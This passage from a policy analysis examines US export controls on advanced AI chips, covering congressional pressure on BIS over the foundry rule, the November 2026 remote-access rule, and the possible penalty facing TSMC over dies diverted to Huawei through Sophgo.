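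On 8 June Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Andy Kim, both on the Banking Committee, asked Kessler at BIS to address custom orders directly. They wrote that controls a company could avoid by placing an order with the world's most advanced foundry "offer no meaningful protection" to national security, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times.

BIS issued more guidance on 17 June, which Warren said again did not mention the foundry rule. But she noticed that BIS had first posted the file under a name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently for "Foundry Due Diligence", and later renamed it. Six days later, Politico reported that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers. The filename alone is weak evidence, but together with that report it suggests that BIS considered answering the question and decided not to.

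Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. According to Warren, he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. Kessler's answer is consistent with the May guidance, but a chipmaker may not recognise a front company, because such companies hide their owners. The foundry rule was useful because it required the foundry to check the die and the designer even when nothing looked suspicious.

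### Warren's demand and Moolenaar's letter

Warren then used the ranking member's statutory right to information, in a letter dated 17 July and made public on 23 July in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). It asked BIS for six categories of records from after 13 May 2025:

- advice to companies on whether they needed licences to ship AI chips to buyers with Chinese parents;
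- advice to foundries and packaging companies on whether they needed licences under the foundry rule;
- licence applications and decisions under that rule;
- any communication with companies about whether its licence requirements were still in effect;
- the foundries' quarterly reports and vetting forms;
- every draft of the 17 June guidance, and any assessment of how non-enforcement had affected the foundry rule.

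Warren set a deadline of 7 August, though the law has none. Her legal claim is strongest for the licence applications and quarterly reports, because companies submitted them to BIS and the law covers information the government has "obtained". BIS could argue that this wording excludes its own drafts and internal assessments.

It is not publicly known whether Warren received the records. She may have received them without saying so, because she could not disclose confidential licensing information without a decision by the full committee. The quarterly reports would be especially useful because they would show whether foundries kept following the rule after May 2025.

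Moolenaar also wrote to Kessler, in a letter that his committee publicised on 10 August. Moolenaar approved of dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, but agreed that the announcement had left it unclear whether TSMC could ship dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He proposed that BIS either issue guidance saying that the worldwide licence requirement still applied to foundries, or formally rescind the rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers.

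Moolenaar wrote that many chip companies already seemed to assume the requirement still applied. If so, fewer dies may have escaped it than Warren feared. But Moolenaar worried that a company could use the ambiguity as a defence if BIS later tried to penalise it.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026, and the rule took effect the same day. Most of it concerns Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres, but it also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

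The rule also makes the foundry presumption harder to overcome. Previously, TSMC could conclude from the technical characteristics of some Chinese designs that they fell outside the controls, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It can no longer do this for the affected customers, so their advanced dies need licences unless an exception applies. Whether the change applies depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

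BIS says in the new rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This supports part of Warren's argument, because the foundry rule's worldwide licence requirement depended on the AI Diffusion Rule.

It is hard to say how much the letters from Congress contributed to the new rule. The rule adopts part of Moolenaar's second proposal, but Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

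### One order under four sets of rules

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 7-nanometre dies from TSMC for delivery there. Each die has 40 billion transistors, and the company plans to package it with HBM. The company falsely says the product will fall below the performance limits for AI chips, and hides its Chinese parent. Neither the company nor its parent is on the Entity List.

From November 2023 to January 2025, the sale needed a licence because the buyer's parent company was Chinese. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes that requirement as worldwide. But a buyer that really was Malaysian needed no licence, and the die had fewer than the 50 billion transistors that would have counted as a warning sign. TSMC had to investigate any other warning signs, but if it saw none, it could easily ship the dies without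 realising that they needed a licence.

From 31 January 2025, TSMC could not rely on the customer's description. The customer was not an approved designer, Malaysia was not among the countries whose designers could be authorised, and the finished product was over the transistor limit. TSMC therefore had to treat the die as an AI chip, which BIS said required a licence for any destination in the world. However, exporters did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Until then, TSMC could have argued that the licence requirement for Malaysia was not yet binding, and BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May.

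After 13 May 2025, BIS's reading was that the sale still needed a licence because of the customer's hidden parent. Warren objected that nothing made TSMC apply for one if the customer appeared to be Malaysian. Moolenaar attributed a stricter reading to much of the industry, under which TSMC needed a licence whoever owned the customer. The AI Diffusion Rule's text gave that reading some support because, as a legal alert on Mondaq points out, BIS had stopped enforcing the rule without formally rescinding it.

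Since 19 November 2026, TSMC has needed a licence to send the dies to Malaysia, even if it believes the customer is Malaysian. The customer now has to deceive BIS's licensing officers as well as TSMC, or pass itself off as American-owned. It could also move to another country. The new rule replaces the worldwide requirement with lists of countries, so an intermediary in an unlisted country may face fewer checks until the commerce secretary adds that country.

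### The cost of the new rule

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC has instructed staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. These customers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC is also looking more closely at owners, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia.

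This is a serious loss for Chinese AI chip designers. One source told Reuters that some of them could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. If so, the earlier controls had left open a legal route to advanced manufacturing, besides any smuggling.

The rule also affects products that have little to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) notes that companies still use 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which are about a decade old, for chips in phones, televisions and cars. Samsung has also paused some shipments, and TSMC has held up orders from some non-Chinese designers while it checks them, according to *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). These pauses are not permanent bans, because further deliveries depend on the results of the checks, according to *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові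 обмеження США* (InternetUA, 2026), a summary of Nikkei Asia's reporting.

South Korean companies may also lose business. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports concern that the rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, because it cuts back the fast route that let approved packagers clear chips for designers in third countries. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still narrow the rule.

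## Penalising TSMC

The foundry rules apply to new orders and leave open whether TSMC should be penalised for the dies that had already reached Huawei through Sophgo. That question came up on 27 February 2025 at Jeffrey Kessler's confirmation hearing before the Banking Committee. Freifeld (2025), in *Report of TSMC chips that went to Huawei 'huge concern'*, reported that Kessler called the shipments "obviously a huge concern" when asked about them and about enforcement more broadly. Kessler said BIS should use "the full scope of enforcement and penalty authorities that it has".

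The written testimony was more guarded. In *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, Kessler (2025) wanted enforcement strong enough to deter violations, but also a "balanced approach" that would not penalise American companies with overly complex rules. The statement doesn't mention TSMC, and Freifeld reported no promise to fine the company or to tell the committee how the case ended. According to Export Compliance Daily, David Peters, now head of enforcement at BIS, was just as general in written answers to the committee that summer. He promised to "consider the full range of penalties available".

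### The reported billion-dollar fine

In April 2025, Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, according to two people who were not named because they were not authorised to speak publicly. They said the potential fine was based on the legal maximum of twice the value of the offending transactions. The department declined to comment. Taiwan's economy minister said the ministry had received no notice of a fine.

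Other sources support parts of this account. The formula is public, and TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it has been answering official requests for information and documents since it reported the matter to the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024. But the claim that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle still comes only from the two unnamed people. They derived the number from the maximum, so it may reflect what the law allows more than what anyone at BIS had decided to ask for.

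### How far the case has got

A civil case at BIS starts with an investigation. If BIS believes a company broke the rules, it typically sends a proposed charging letter, which usually gives the dates and value of the alleged violations and the formula for the penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond, according to Reuters.

Many companies settle at this point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), signed by Peters, ended one such case. BIS had sent Bosch, a German engineering company, a proposed charging letter alleging 109 violations, and Bosch admitted the conduct and agreed to pay. If a company won't settle, BIS can bring formal charges before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the under secretary. Kessler could therefore make BIS's final decision in a contested case against TSMC.

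The investigation of TSMC is on the public record, but as of early December 2026 there was no public report of a charge, a settlement or a decision to drop the matter. TSMC's annual report lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. The latest sign that the case was still open is a letter of 6 August 2026, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), in which Moolenaar wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty". He may have been repeating the press reports.

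BIS may have gone further without the public knowing, because a proposed charging letter can stay private until the case ends. Two years without an announcement is also fairly normal. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, paid a penalty in February 2026 for shipments made in 2021 and 2022.

BIS moved much faster to stop the supply. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending AI chips made on 7-nanometre or newer processes to China, and added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

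### What BIS would have to prove

The most obvious charge is that TSMC supplied Huawei without a licence. Because TSMC made the dies in Taiwan, BIS would have to rely on the foreign direct product rule. The version of the rule that applies to Huawei has one condition about equipment and another about knowledge.

The equipment condition should be easy to meet, because TSMC's factories use American technology. In the Bosch case, BIS claimed jurisdiction over motion sensors made in Germany partly because the machines that deposited thin layers of silicon on them were the product of US technology, even though the machines' maker was not American.

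Knowledge is much harder to establish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), says that a wafer maker needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that Huawei is a party to the transaction involving the finished chip or a product containing it. If TSMC had no such knowledge, this rule does not bring the die under US jurisdiction. By contrast, the Bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* shows that the versions of the rule for military and satellite goods depend on the destination country.

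"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. TSMC maintains that it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and Sophgo appears to have passed off Huawei's design as its own, according to TechSpot, citing Reuters. TechSpot accepts that TSMC could not have known where the chip would end up, but argues that the order should have looked suspicious because a small company known mostly for its links to Bitmain, a supplier of bitcoin-mining hardware, was buying a complex and expensive AI chip.

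That sounds more like carelessness than conscious disregard. TSMC's earlier work on the similar Ascend 910 is more damaging. To prove knowledge, BIS would probably need internal messages showing that someone at TSMC noticed the resemblance or chose not to check for one.

Bosch knew that its customer was Huawei but misunderstood the law. A compliance employee confused the foreign direct product rule with an older test based on the share of a product's American content. Managers relied on that advice for four years, even after suppliers warned them that the rule might cover Bosch's sensors. Misreading the rule did not excuse Bosch. TSMC, by contrast, says it didn't know a fact on which the rule depends.

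BIS could avoid this problem with a charge that does not involve Huawei. The China-wide controls require a licence to make sufficiently powerful AI chips for any customer there, and TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a chip of this design for any company headquartered in China. BIS would have to show that the die exceeded the performance limits in force when TSMC shipped it. Kessler's July 2026 testimony about Chinese front companies suggests a similar reading of the law.

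This looks like the easier case for BIS. TSMC's likely answer is in its latest annual report, which says that controls on some chips depend on features that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". The same passage in its report for 2024 didn't include this point. BIS conceded much the same point when it wrote the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. But BIS doesn't generally have to prove intent in a civil case, so the argument may do more to reduce a fine than to prevent one.

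### What the fine could be

The maximum civil fine per violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*.

Moolenaar wrote in his letter, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. The maximum penalty would be twice that, or $1 billion, which matches Reuters' figure. Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of the matching design, which works out to about $170 a die. If BIS could prove violations for only two million of them, those dies would be worth about $330 million, and the maximum would fall to about $670 million.

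Companies often pay much less than the maximum penalty. The table compares four settlements over sales to Huawei or SMIC. Its last column shows what TSMC would pay if it settled for the same share of a $1 billion maximum as each company did.

| Company | Recipient | Value of sales | Penalty | Share of maximum | Same share for TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 14% | $140 million |
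| Bosch | Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 25% | $250 million |
| Exyte | SMIC | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 27% | $270 million |
| Applied Materials | SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 100% | $1 billion |

Four cases can't predict a fifth, especially when the facts differ this much. They do show how much discretion BIS has.

Seagate, which sold Huawei hard disk drives, settled in 2023 under the Biden administration. In March 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines". Bosch settled in June 2026 for half the value of its sales. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Bosch credit for stopping the sales at once, reporting them promptly, cooperating fully and spending heavily on better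 compliance. BIS also suspended about $3.6 million of the penalty to offset profits that Bosch agreed to give up in a parallel deal with the Justice Department.

Applied Materials received no discount on its $252 million penalty. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the company sent ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. The announcement does not name the Chinese customer, but Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies it as SMIC and counts 56 unlawful shipments.

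This case shows that some American chipmaking equipment reached SMIC illegally, which partly answers a question the Mate 60 Pro raised. It does not show that SMIC used those machines to make Huawei's chip. BIS penalised the supplier, not SMIC.

BIS has also pursued much smaller cases. Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, paid a penalty after distributors working with its Chinese subsidiary passed goods to SMIC's Beijing unit. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, Exyte had reported the matter itself, and the goods were in the least restricted category, meaning they normally need no licence unless the buyer or use is a problem. Coastal PVA, a semiconductor equipment maker, settled in April 2026 over sales of goods in the same category to Chinese companies on a US export-restriction list, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That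 Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026).

### Proposals to raise the maximum

BIS's head of enforcement thinks the limits are too low. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in February that the fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Peters compared the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per transaction that the government can impose under the arms export law. That comparison matters for small sales, but the limit in a case as large as TSMC's depends on the multiple of the transaction value.

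A House bill, the ECRA Penalty Increase Act from the Texas Republican Keith Self, would raise the fixed sum in the statute from $300,000 to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). Four times the value of $500 million of dies would be $2 billion. But the bill would apply only to violations after it became law (LegisTrack, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2025), so it would not affect what TSMC owes for past sales. LegisTrack lists it as still in committee. In the Senate, a change to ECRA would normally go through the Banking Committee.

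CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that fines are already rising under existing law, while the government has reduced training and outreach to help companies comply.

### A heavy fine or a light one

The case for a heavy fine rests mostly on deterrence, and TSMC's accounts strengthen it. The company's gross margin in 2024 was 56.1%. If the Sophgo orders were about as profitable as the rest of its business, $500 million of sales would have brought in about $280 million in gross profit. A fine set at the same percentage of the maximum as Bosch's would be about $250 million, which is less than that profit. Even a $1 billion fine would equal only about a week of TSMC's 2025 net income of $55.2 billion.

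The industry would still notice a fine of that size. According to Peters, BIS's enforcement arm brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties in all of fiscal 2025.

The best argument for restraint is that TSMC went to the authorities. BIS relies on companies to report problems that its investigators would otherwise miss, and Peters presented the Bosch settlement as a way to encourage such reports. If TSMC paid the same share as Applied Materials, another foundry that found a suspicious die might not report it.

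But how much credit TSMC deserves depends on when it notified Washington. BIS's rules reserve formal credit for companies that come forward before the government has learned of the problem from another source and begun an inquiry. By one account, TSMC notified Washington only after TechInsights had contacted it. Bosch also admitted violations, whereas TSMC has said only that the chip "might have been diverted".

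American dependence on TSMC is a fairly weak argument against a fine. In March 2025 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, including five more chip facilities. When Reuters reported the possible fine a month later, Washington and Taipei were starting to renegotiate their trade relationship, which gave the administration a reason to delay or bargain. But a $1 billion fine would equal 1% of the planned investment and seems unlikely to make TSMC abandon its American factories.

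American dependence on TSMC matters much more for the other civil penalty, a denial of export privileges, which could cut the company off from American machines and parts. Nvidia and Apple rely on TSMC's factories, so this penalty would also hurt American chip designers. A settlement could instead require outside checks on how TSMC vets its customers, similar to the audits of its compliance programme that Applied Materials had to accept. Because TSMC is so profitable, these checks might change its behaviour more than the fine would.
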